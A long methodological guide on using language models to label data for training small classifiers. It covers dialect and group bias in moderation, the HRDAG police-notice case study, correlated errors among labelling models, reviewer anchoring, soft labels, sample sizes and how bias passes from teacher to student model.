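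The choice of labellers also matters. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and a smaller group rate 571 more. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to find anti-Black posts offensive and more likely to find African American English offensive. A platform that hires labellers without checking for such beliefs may get labels that lead it to wrongly remove Black users' posts and leave up posts that attack Black people.

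These studies do not show whether people or language models are more biased about dialect, because neither study tested both on the same messages. The human figures come from real tweets and Törnberg's from matched sentences. In other languages, native speakers did better than the moderation systems in nearly every comparison by Sabadin and colleagues, although in French they labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases as hateful.

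Disagreement among human labellers can also show which messages are open to dispute. *Unveiling the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Detecting Offensive Language* (2025) found that models are often overconfident about such messages, so a soft label of 0.95 from a labelling model does not mean that 95% of people would agree with it.

### A test plan for a moderation team

If a delivery platform has a rule against threats and hateful abuse, for example, its test set should contain harmless messages that a labelling model might wrongly flag, each paired with an abusive message in similar language. Without the abusive messages, a model could pass by flagging nothing. The table gives examples.

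| What to test | Harmless | Abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | "I been out here ten minutes, ain't nobody answering" | "I been out here ten minutes, you gon' get hurt" |
| Identity terms | "Leave it with my neighbour, the Muslim guy" | "I don't bring food to Muslims" |
| Quoted slurs | "Your driver called me a [slur]" | "Open the door, [slur]" |
| Reclaimed slurs | "Two queer dads say thank you!" | "Typical queer, can't even tip" |

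For the dialect test, each message also needs a version in standard English, and speakers of the dialect should write or check both versions. For identity terms, the team can replace "Muslim" with "gay", "deaf", "Black" or "tall" and see whether the verdict changes. Swapping in "tall" measures how often the verdict changes when the new word names no protected group.

Quoted slurs deserve particular attention because people who report abuse often quote it. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the smallest Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of messages that objected to hate speech and 52% of reclaimed slurs. A small model trained on such labels could block a customer's complaint about a racist courier.

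The team can run the pairs as it would matched loan or patient files, but should count refusals as well as verdicts. The formula for matched files also gives the number of dialect pairs needed. If 15% of pairs change verdict, the team needs about 150 pairs to detect a 9-point gap, the size of Törnberg's average toxicity gap. If 10% change, it needs about 320 to detect a 5-point gap.

The team should supplement invented pairs with real messages from the platform. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) recommends using labels from people rather than an automatic detector to find messages in a dialect, because recognising dialect from text is difficult and contested. The team can then report, for each dialect and language, the share of harmless messages flagged and the share of abusive messages missed.

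Sabadin and colleagues calculate how many messages this takes. If the usual error rate is 10%, the team needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language whose rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 for a difference of 5 points. It needs that many harmless messages and that many abusive ones. With only 100 cases per language, ten languages with identical true error rates would still show a gap of about 9 points between the best and worst by chance. To check whether chance could explain a gap, the team can repeatedly shuffle the results between languages and count how often a gap at least as large appears.

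At least two people who know the dialect or language should label the same test messages without seeing the model's labels. The team can then fairly compare the model's labels with the human labels it could buy instead. If the model is clearly worse than these people in Arabic but as good in English, the team can use it for English messages and have Arabic speakers label the Arabic ones.

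## Collecting the labels and training the small model

When a California police agency opens an internal investigation into an officer, it must notify the officer in writing. The notice names the allegations and the person under investigation, so researchers look for it early when they open a misconduct file. *Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely* (Andrews, 2026) describes how the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that analyses data on human rights abuses, and a partner clinic trained a small model to find these notices among about 2.8 million pages of police records. Many files contain several documents scanned together, so the model predicts whether each page is the first page of a notice to the officer under investigation.

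### Writing the instruction

The team's instruction required a page to address the officer, tell them that they were under investigation, state or strongly imply allegations against them, and be the first page of the notice. If any requirement was unclear or missing, the labelling model had to answer "OTHER". That rule gives every doubtful page a negative label, although the team later preferred a small model that missed few notices, even if it raised more false alarms. A lender that told a labelling model to reject every applicant whose file was unclear would teach its small model to reject people with unusual files, such as those who earn part of their income in cash.

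Forcing a yes or no also makes labels harder to check. Suppose 200 of 1,000 chat messages could reasonably count either way under a rule against threats. If moderators label 60 of the 200 as threats and the model labels 140, they disagree on at least 80 messages, even if they would agree on which ones are unclear. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared five commercial models on toxicity ratings in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. When they used the usual method of comparing each verdict with a single human label, they picked a model that performed 34% worse than the one they picked when they allowed for more than one reasonable answer. A "maybe" option avoids much of this problem. HRDAG gave this option to its human reviewers but not to its first labelling model.

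A clearer rule leaves fewer unclear cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labeled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same written rules as 13 language models. When they rewrote the rules for one task with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, their agreement with each other rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several recent models came close to that level, but two older models with 7 billion parameters did worse with the longer instruction.

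Some terms in a scoring guide are hard to define. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a guide that uses terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints", which different political traditions understand differently. A labelling model has to apply one reading of such terms, and the deployer may never learn which. Asking the model to explain its verdicts on a few dozen borderline cases can reveal that reading before the deployer pays for the full set of labels.

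### Choosing the cases

Notices are so rare that a random sample of pages would contain few of them. The HRDAG team therefore checked each page for nine word patterns, such as "internal affairs", "this is to inform you" or a memo's "TO:" line, and counted how many it matched. The team sampled pages with high, medium and low counts, but took more from the high group. It also limited the number of pages from each county, because formats vary and the small model might otherwise have learned one county's template.

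This gave the team 1,648 labelled pages, of which 291 (18%) were notices. The sample is good for training, but its share of notices and its many lookalikes make it unlike the full collection of 2.8 million pages, so error rates measured on it do not apply directly to the collection. The word patterns also affect what the small model can learn, because a notice with unusual wording had little chance of entering the sample. In the same way, a hospital that picked complaints for labelling by searching for "chest pain" would miss patients who describe the pain in other words.

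The deployer can keep the benefits of such a sample by drawing pages at random within each group and recording the sampling rate for each group. If it labels one in 10 pages from the high group and one in 1,000 from the low group, each sampled page from the low group counts as 1,000 pages when the deployer estimates error rates for the whole collection.

### Choosing a model and a prompt

HRDAG used two labelling models in sequence. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, read the text of each page and proposed a label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed the proposals using both the text and an image of the page, which showed the layout, the redactions and whether a name was the recipient's or only on the copy list. The images improved the labels, but the small model trained on these labels reads only text, so it cannot learn a distinction that Claude drew from an image unless certain words in the text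 correlate with it.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of model and prompt wording matters. The title refers to "p-hacking", the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. They ran 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, using 199 prompts and collecting 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, and compared each result with the one from human labels. A deployer that compares a labelling model's approval rates for two groups of applicants is testing the same kind of hypothesis.

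The table shows how often the labels led to a wrong conclusion. The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference.

| Source of labels | Found a difference that human labels did not show | Missed a real difference | Reversed a real difference | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

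GPT-4o's labels produced a false difference between groups three times as often as random labels did. This suggests that GPT-4o made systematic errors that affected the two groups unevenly. In one task, even some labels with an F1 score of 93% led to the wrong conclusion about half the time.

Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Someone limited to the seven best models could still produce a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hide a real one in 68.1%. A deployer that tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the smallest racial gap may therefore have picked a prompt whose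 gap was small by chance. It should record every combination it tries and retest the chosen one on new cases.

No general style of prompt did much to prevent wrong conclusions. Including examples or adding detail accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in whether a conclusion was wrong, while the task accounted for 21%. Individual rewordings could still change a model's accuracy considerably. As a simple check, *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes rewording the instruction several times without changing its meaning and counting how often the labels stay the same. It found that labels varied substantially on tasks that require interpretation.

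Nakamura and colleagues are more optimistic about current models. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed best with each other, their average agreement was 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. The models also tended to disagree with the researchers on the same texts that the researchers disagreed about among themselves. They conclude that much apparent model error is ambiguity in the text or the rule. Ambiguity cannot explain all of the results in *Large Language Model Hacking*, because Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed. However, Baumann and colleagues used older models, and many of the wrong conclusions concerned differences that were barely significant or just short of significance. Nakamura and colleagues did not test whether the models' errors fell mainly on one group.

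### Hard verdicts and soft labels

HRDAG trained its small model on hard labels, which Andrews lists as a limitation. A soft label could have recorded that an order to surrender equipment looks somewhat like a notice of investigation.

Getting useful soft labels takes some work, as Frazer describes in an account of Superhuman's document classifiers. One method is to ask the labelling model how confident it is, and another is to read the probabilities it computes for each possible next piece of text when it writes its answer. Superhuman found that the computed probabilities worked better, although it had put little effort into the prompt for stated confidence. But about 99% of the computed probabilities were above 0.95 or below 0.05, so they carried little more information than hard labels.

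Superhuman therefore averaged the probabilities of several GPT and Gemini models. It deliberately included a weaker model, because the strongest ones rarely showed any doubt. The result still resembled a vote count, with a score of 100% when all the models agreed, 83% when one dissented and 66% when two did. The engineers then softened the labels for short texts, since a snippet of 50 characters may not show whether someone is writing a review or a story. They used temperature scaling, which for probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on amounts to

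new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

where T is the temperature. With two classes and T = 2, a probability of 0.83 becomes 0.69, while 0.9999 becomes 0.99. Doubtful labels become noticeably softer, near-certain ones hardly change, and the most likely label stays the same. The engineers chose to soften texts below about 500 characters after reading examples, so the labels partly express their own view of which texts are uncertain.

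Training on soft labels improved the classifiers' area under the precision-recall curve, a standard measure of how well they find the right cases, by 10%. The most likely label differed from the earlier hard label in only 2% of cases, so Frazer attributes most of the gain to the information soft labels carry about close calls. Frazer does not say who labelled the test cases. If language models did, part of the gain may come from imitating those models more closely. A score of 0.83 means only that one model in six gave a different label, and the other five may have made the same mistake.

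### When several labelling models make the same mistakes

A majority vote corrects errors only if the models make different ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main test used 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The models judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Their majority vote was 72.0% accurate, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

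Kohli expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes. If k models have an average correlation r between their errors, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.18. However many models of this kind a team adds, the total cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

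*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern with 15 models. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

| Test | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kohli, main test | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, same task with other texts | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
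| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

A panel still protects a team that does not know which model is best from choosing a worse one. In Kohli's main test, the panel was wrong on 28% of pairs, and the individual models on 28% to 36%. But a team could usually identify one of the better models with a few hundred human labels, which would cost less than running nine models on every case.

Using stronger models does not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

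Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

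In tests on 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly under a second method of measuring the models' judgments. Both methods used the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary labels.

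The formula shows why accuracy matters more than variety. If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they will both accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with one that accepts 5% of false claims reduces this to 2.9%.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports another limit, the share of cases that every model gets wrong. On one set of mathematics problems, all 17 models tested failed on 5.2% of the items. On a set of graduate science questions, at least one model got each question right. At least one model was also right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but a vote could not show which one.

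Using several models is more useful for finding cases that need a person. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided the human coders. A team can send the cases on which the models disagree to people and use them to improve the instruction. It should also send a random sample of the cases on which the models agree. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs but wrong on 29 of these, and checking only disagreements would have missed all 29.

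Gorbett and colleagues suggest a check that needs no human labels. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example whether a notice is addressed to the officer under investigation and whether it is addressed to someone else. If two models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. The check misses models whose wrong answers are consistent with each other.

Shared errors also matter to people who apply to more than one organisation. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently. Lenders that train small models on labels from different companies' language models could likewise refuse many of the same people.

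### Having people check a part

HRDAG's reviewers checked pages in a tool that showed GPT-4o-mini's label, its confidence and its reason above the text. They pressed one key to accept the label, another to reverse it and a third to mark the page as unclear. They judged about 88% of the labels correct, 7% wrong and 5% ambiguous. Their verdicts replaced the language models' labels wherever both existed.

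Showing people the language model's label before they choose their own can save effort, but it can also influence their answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 online workers label quotations from community discussions, with five workers on each quotation. Without suggestions, the workers' majority labels included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When other workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the tool displayed them. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 when measured against the unassisted labels and 0.79 when measured against the assisted ones, although GPT-4's own labels were the same. The workers who saw suggestions were not faster.

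These tasks were more subjective than recognising a police notice, and trained reviewers may resist suggestions better than online workers. Even so, HRDAG's 88% is probably somewhat too high. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers from text, more safely revealed the model's label only after the person had made a judgment. A deployer needs at least this much separation between the model's labels and the reviewers' judgments when it builds its reference set.

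The team then compared Claude's verdicts with its reviewers' on about 460 pages where both had given a clear answer. Claude and the reviewers agreed on 91.5% of these pages and disagreed on roughly 39. On borderline pages, such as interview memos, orders to surrender equipment and notices of discipline, Claude leaned towards yes by a factor of about three. The team recorded this bias but did not correct it.

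Part of Claude's apparent lean toward yes may come from the reviewers' own lean toward no. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to answer no in doubtful cases, and the reviewers saw its answer before giving their own, which may have influenced them. These labels don't show where the boundary should lie, so someone has to decide whether an order to surrender equipment counts as a notice and write that decision into the instruction.

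### Choosing features and training

The team turned each page into counts of words and word pairs, giving less weight to those that appear on almost every page. It also tried sentence embeddings, which represent a text's overall meaning as a list of numbers, but they did worse with every classifier. A notice to a witness and a notice to the officer under investigation mean nearly the same thing and differ in only a few phrases. The team therefore added five features that indicate the reader's role, such as whether "you" appears near "subject" or near "witness".

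The next step was to compare four kinds of small model by cross-validation, which splits the labelled pages into five parts, trains each model on four, tests it on the fifth and repeats until every part has been used for testing. Recall is the share of real notices that the model finds, and precision is the share of flagged pages that are notices. Average precision summarises both across all thresholds for flagging a page.

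| Small model | Recall | Precision | Average precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 0.849 | 0.746 | 0.882 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.715 | 0.867 | 0.885 |
| Random forest | 0.677 | 0.908 | 0.882 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.639 | 0.721 | 0.810 |

The team chose logistic regression because it found the most notices and has readable weights. Readability is the better reason, because the recall figures all use a threshold of 0.5 and the top three models are almost equal in average precision. A lower threshold would probably have brought the tree models' recall closer to that of logistic regression. The weights showed that "you are the subject" counted strongly for a notice (+1.53) and "you are a witness" strongly against (−1.27). They also showed that a few features reflected particular agencies and names. In a lending model, features like these could act as proxies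 for protected traits.

For the final test, the team trained the model only on the 1,186 pages without human verdicts and tested it on 462 pages that people had checked. It found 101 of the 109 notices (recall 0.927) and raised 38 false alarms (precision 0.727). Claude's tendency to answer yes may have caused some of the false alarms, but the team had also weighted the rare notices more heavily in training, which raises the model's scores. Some of the flagged pages were also later pages of real notices.

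An ensemble that averaged the scores of logistic regression and a random forest had looked better in cross-validation, but its advantage disappeared on the human-checked pages. Claude had supplied about 72% of the labels in cross-validation, in both the training and test parts. Suppose Claude usually labels orders to surrender equipment as notices. A flexible model can learn this habit, which will raise its cross-validation score because Claude labelled most of the test pages too, but will produce errors on pages with human labels. Andrews thinks that the random forest had picked up quirks of this kind. A deployer that compares small models only on the labelling model's verdicts will tend to choose the one that best imitates the labelling model.

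The results on the 462 pages may be slightly optimistic, because the team used those pages in the cross-validation that guided the choice of model and also used them to pick thresholds. Testing on a new sample of human-labelled pages would settle this.

The team can use the same model for different purposes by changing the threshold. At a threshold of 0.42, it finds 95% of the notices in the test set with a precision of 0.69, and at 0.63 it finds 81% with a precision of 0.88. Across the whole collection, 91.4% of pages score below 0.1. Andrews suggests rejecting these automatically, because no notice in the test set scored that low. But the test set has only 109 notices, so up to about 3% of similar notices could still score below 0.1, and oddly worded ones might do so more often.

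HRDAG can accept such errors because its model searches for documents and does not decide anyone's credit or care. A false alarm takes a reader a moment to dismiss, and a missed notice leaves a gap in a research file. If a lender's small model flagged bad risks with the same precision, 38 of every 139 applicants it refused would have deserved a loan, and nobody would read their files again. A bias that the team could leave uncorrected in police records would decide the outcome for every borderline applicant in lending.

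## Measuring what the small model has inherited

A lender that trains a small model on a language model's verdicts has to check both models, because the small one can repeat the language model's errors and add its own. The lender can use its reference set for both checks, but it must keep those cases out of the training data and out of the labelling prompt, where teams often put examples with their answers.

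### Three comparisons for each group

The lender should run both models on every reference case, using the same prompt, features and decision threshold that it will use in practice. It then compares each model's decisions with the correct answers and with the other model's decisions. It does this separately for each group, because a model can be accurate overall and still make many errors on one group.

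Suppose the reference set contains 200 creditworthy applicants from group A and 200 from group B, with these verdicts:

| Labelling model | Small model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Approves | Approves | 152 | 151 |
| Approves | Refuses | 28 | 9 |
| Refuses | Approves | 14 | 13 |
| Refuses | Refuses | 6 | 27 |

The labelling model wrongly refuses 10% of group A and 20% of group B, while the small model wrongly refuses 17% and 18%. The gap between the groups shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1, mostly because the small model wrongly refuses 14 more people in group A, while group B's rate falls by only 2 points.

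Comparing the two models' wrong refusals helps to find their cause. In group B, 27 of the small model's 36 wrong refusals repeat the labelling model's, so the labels are the likely cause. In group A, 28 of the 34 are new, which points to a problem in training, such as too few cases or a missing feature. The overall rate of agreement would mislead the lender, because the models agree on 89% of these applicants in group B and only 79% in group A, although the small model performs slightly better for group A.

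Both models judge the same people, so McNemar's test for matched pairs can show whether a change is more than chance. The split of 28 to 14 in group A is significant, but the small improvement in group B, a split of 9 to 13, is not and may be due to chance.

The small model can repeat the labelling model's errors without having inherited them, because some creditworthy applicants look risky on paper and almost any model would refuse them. If the lender has enough correct labels, it can use them to train a second small model of the same design and test it on the same applicants. If this model also refuses 20 of the 27 people in group B, the labelling model's verdicts explain few of the repeated errors.

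### Why the labelling model's own labels make a poor test

It is tempting to hold back some of the machine-labelled cases and test the small model on those, because they cost nothing extra. But that test measures imitation. Let a be the labelling model's accuracy, c the share of all cases on which the small model corrects it, and d the share on which the small model makes a new error. With two possible verdicts,

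accuracy against the correct answers = a + c − d

agreement with the labelling model = 1 − c − d

Each error that the small model corrects raises its accuracy but lowers its agreement with the labelling model. Suppose the labelling model is right 87% of the time, as in the earlier loan example. One small model copies it closely, correcting its errors in 0.5% of cases and introducing new ones in another 0.5%, so its accuracy is 87% and its agreement is 99%. A second small model doesn't learn one of the labelling model's systematic errors. It corrects 8% of cases and introduces errors in 2%, so its accuracy is 93% but its agreement is only 90%. A lender that tested both against the labelling model's verdicts would choose the first, less accurate model, much as the police-files team nearly chose an ensemble whose lead vanished on human-checked pages.

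The same test hides bias between groups. A perfect copy of the labelling model in the loan example would wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 20% in group B. It would show no errors in either group when measured against the labelling model's verdicts.

### How many reference cases to collect

The number of cases depends on the size of the gap that the lender wants to detect. Let a and b now be the false refusal rates in the two groups and m their average. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of deserving cases needed in each group is

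n = [1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

For false refusal rates of 10% and 20%, this gives 199 deserving applicants per group. Only deserving applicants count, because nobody else can be wrongly refused. If 60% of applicants are deserving, the lender needs about 332 cases per group, or 664 for two groups. An expert who spends two minutes on each case could label them all in about 22 hours.

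Smaller gaps take many more cases to detect. To detect the difference between rates of 10% and 15%, each group needs 686 deserving applicants, or about 1,144 cases. The number of cases needed also rises when few people deserve the favourable decision. In triage, these people are the urgent patients. If one patient in ten is urgent, a hospital needs 1,990 cases per group to detect the difference between 10% and 20%.

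The deployer should sample each group separately. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, a random sample would need about 6,640 people to include 332 from that group.

### Small models that copy the pattern of errors

Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, tested the method on 14 classification tasks from published social science. The human labels were in password-protected archives, so GPT-4 had probably not seen them in training. For each task, the researchers adjusted the prompt using 250 human-labelled texts, had GPT-4 label 1,000 more, and trained small text encoders on those labels. They tested every model on another 1,000 human-labelled texts. The table shows the median scores for GPT-4 and for one of the encoders, BERT.

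| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| BERT, 1,000 GPT-4 labels | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| BERT, 1,000 human labels | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| BERT, 250 human labels | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

Measured by F1, BERT did nearly as well when trained on GPT-4's labels as on the same number of human labels, and much better than when trained on a quarter as many human labels. But GPT-4 flagged texts too readily, and the BERT trained on its labels did the same. About half of the texts it flagged were false alarms, compared with 29% for the BERT trained on human labels. A moderation team that compared only F1 scores would not notice that one model wrongly blocks many more messages.

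The results varied between small models. RoBERTa, another small text encoder, had a median F1 of 0.42 when trained on GPT-4's labels and 0.55 when trained on human labels. Pangakis and Wolken warn that a small model will not remove bias from its labels and might magnify it, but they did not test this because they did not compare results across groups of people.

Lu and Smith found larger losses with weaker labelling models. They trained RoBERTa five times on each set of labels. The table compares human labels with those from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and its last two columns show the share of predictions that stayed the same in all five runs.

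| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, Qwen labels | Unchanged, human labels | Unchanged, Qwen labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews | 93.8% | 93.0% | 90% | 87% |
| Product categories | 96.3% | 92.7% | 95% | 69% |
| Political manifestos | 83.6% | 71.5% | 82% | 30% |
| Toxic tweets | 91.1% | 83.9% | 89% | 77% |

On film reviews, the source of the labels hardly mattered. On toxic tweets, the average F1 across classes, with rare and common classes weighted equally, fell from 75 to 57 out of 100. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that both Qwen and the small model did worst on the rare classes. A larger labelling model did not always help. Labels from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen gave 86.9% accuracy on toxic tweets, better than those from the larger version, but only 66.1% on product categories.

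A deployer can check whether accuracy stops improving early, as it did for Lu and Smith, by training the small model on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 labels and testing each version on the reference set. If agreement with the labelling model keeps rising while accuracy against the correct answers stays flat, more labels of the same kind will not help.

Because the predictions were so unstable, one training run gives a poor estimate of how a set of labels affects a group. The deployer should train several versions, compare their false refusal rates, and then test the exact version it puts into use.

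### A small model that beat its labelling models

A small model can also be more accurate than the models that labelled its data. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025) had three open language models judge whether news sentences contained biased wording, and used the majority vote as the label. They balanced the sentences by political leaning and label, which left 48,330. They trained RoBERTa on about 34,000 of these and tested it on 1,000 sentences labelled by experts. The scores below are Matthews correlations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

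| Model | Score |
|---|---:|
| Labelling models, separately | 0.569 to 0.614 |
| Their majority vote | 0.639 |
| RoBERTa, 34,000 machine labels | 0.662 |
| RoBERTa, 3,000 machine labels | 0.638 |
| RoBERTa, 3,000 expert labels | 0.678 |

The small model scored higher than each labelling model and higher than their vote. This fits the theory that training averages out random errors, although the lead over the vote was small and each score comes from a single training run. The version trained on expert labels did best on this test, partly because its training data came from the same collection. On a different collection, the version trained on machine labels scored higher (0.205 against 0.174), but both did badly.

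The researchers then changed details that should not affect the verdict. When they replaced one minority with another, for example by changing "Buddha" to "Christ", the small model trained on machine labels changed its verdict in 14.8% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the one trained on expert labels. The model trained on machine labels was therefore more sensitive to which group a sentence mentioned, even though it was more accurate than the models that had labelled its data. Horych and colleagues did not run the swap test on the labelling models, so their results don't show whether the small model inherited this sensitivity or developed it in training.

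### Gaps that human labels or better labels reduced

*Not in My Backyard* (Karr, Herbst and colleagues, 2025) studied how people in ten American cities talk about homelessness in social media posts, news and council meetings. Trained annotators labelled 1,698 texts in 16 overlapping categories, and GPT-4.1 labelled another 48,389. One category was opposition to having shelters or housing nearby. All six language models in the study assigned this category more often than the annotators did. GPT-4.1's share was 4.0 percentage points higher than the annotators', and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's was 27.4 points higher.

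The errors followed patterns. The researchers examined 117 texts that at least three models had wrongly labelled as opposition. About a third contained a question mark, compared with 10% of the texts that the models had correctly not labelled as opposition. Words about housing or homelessness were also more common in the mislabelled texts, but verbs expressing opposition were rarer than in texts that really opposed housing. One post that four models mislabelled only complained about which city the affordable housing was in. A text encoder can easily learn cues like question marks and housing words, so a small model is likely to inherit errors of this kind.

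Yet when Karr and colleagues trained small encoders on GPT-4.1's labels, the excess almost vanished. The gap was −1.1 points for BERT and 0.0 for RoBERTa and ModernBERT. They used half of the human-labelled texts to set each category's threshold and measured the gap on the other half. The thresholds probably explain most of this drop, because a higher threshold makes a model flag fewer texts regardless of what it has learned.

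A gap of zero means only that the total is right, because missed texts and false alarms can cancel out, as they did in the hate-speech totals that Kotte examined. The human-labelled set contained only 42 opposing texts, so about 21 were in the half used for testing. Karr and colleagues warn that small models inherit GPT-4.1's errors in other categories.

ModernBERT averaged an F1 of 35 out of 100 across all categories when trained with GPT-4.1's labels, and 25 when trained only on the much smaller set of human labels. GPT-4.1 itself scored about 43. BERT gained less from GPT-4.1's labels, and RoBERTa gained nothing.

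For later audits, the researchers suggest checking about 200 texts at a time for a category that covers 5% of them. This gives a rough estimate of the category's share, but only about ten of the texts will belong to the category. If a model misses three of those ten, its true miss rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Comparing error rates between groups takes far more cases.

In medicine, labels from a language model have come with smaller gaps between groups of patients. Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues, in *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, trained and tested image models on 243,331 chest X-rays with two sets of labels. An older program produced one set by applying fixed rules to radiologists' reports, and a language model extracted the other from the reports. The researchers measured how often the image models wrongly reported no abnormality, which can mean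 a missed illness. With the language model's labels, the difference in this rate between Black and White patients fell from 7.1 to 5.4 percentage points for an ordinary image model, and by similar amounts for two models pre-trained on medical images. The gaps between age groups fell by 35–46%.

The researchers did not expect this, and suggest that the language model's labels were more accurate and consistent. The language model's task was also easier than judging a patient, because a radiologist had already written down the conclusion. If radiologists overlook more illness in one group, both sets of labels will contain that bias. The conference abstract does not state which labels were treated as correct in the tests. If the researchers tested each model on the kind of labels they had trained it on, part of the improvement may come from the difference in test labels.

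### Indirect evidence from other kinds of teacher

Researchers have studied the transfer of bias more closely in settings where the teacher is not a language model supplying labels. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network to classify the gender of faces on a mix of races that made it less accurate for one race. A student trained on a different mix, without the teacher, was roughly fair. When the student was also trained to imitate the teacher's probabilities, its overall accuracy rose, but it improved less on the race for which the teacher was less accurate, even though it had correct labels throughout.

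Ojha and colleagues explain this with a simple case. Suppose teacher and student each give every feature a weight and add up the results. If the student sees only hard labels, many sets of weights may fit them. If it sees the teacher's exact scores, each case gives it one equation:

w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ + b = teacher's score

With m features, m + 1 suitably varied cases are enough to determine all the weights and the constant b. The student then matches the teacher exactly, even on kinds of case missing from the training data. A language model is far more complicated than a weighted sum, so a logistic regression cannot copy it this way. Still, the argument shows why soft labels can carry more of a teacher's bias than the same number of hard ones.

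A teacher's probabilities can also pass its fairness on to the student. In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) varied the temperature, the setting that softens those probabilities. In one experiment, they used BERT to train the smaller DistilBERT to detect toxic posts. They measured the gaps between groups in correct detections and in false alarms, and reported the larger one.

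| Model | Gap by race (points) | Gap by gender (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| BERT, the teacher | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| DistilBERT without a teacher | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| DistilBERT, temperature 1 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| DistilBERT, temperature 9 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

At the higher temperature, the student's gaps moved much closer to the teacher's, and its gender gap became slightly smaller. The trend did not hold in image experiments at temperatures of 20 and above, where the teacher's probabilities were nearly equal and carried little information. The teacher was fairer than the unaided student in these tests, so they do not show that a high temperature would reduce the bias a student inherits from an unfair labelling model, and it might increase that bias.

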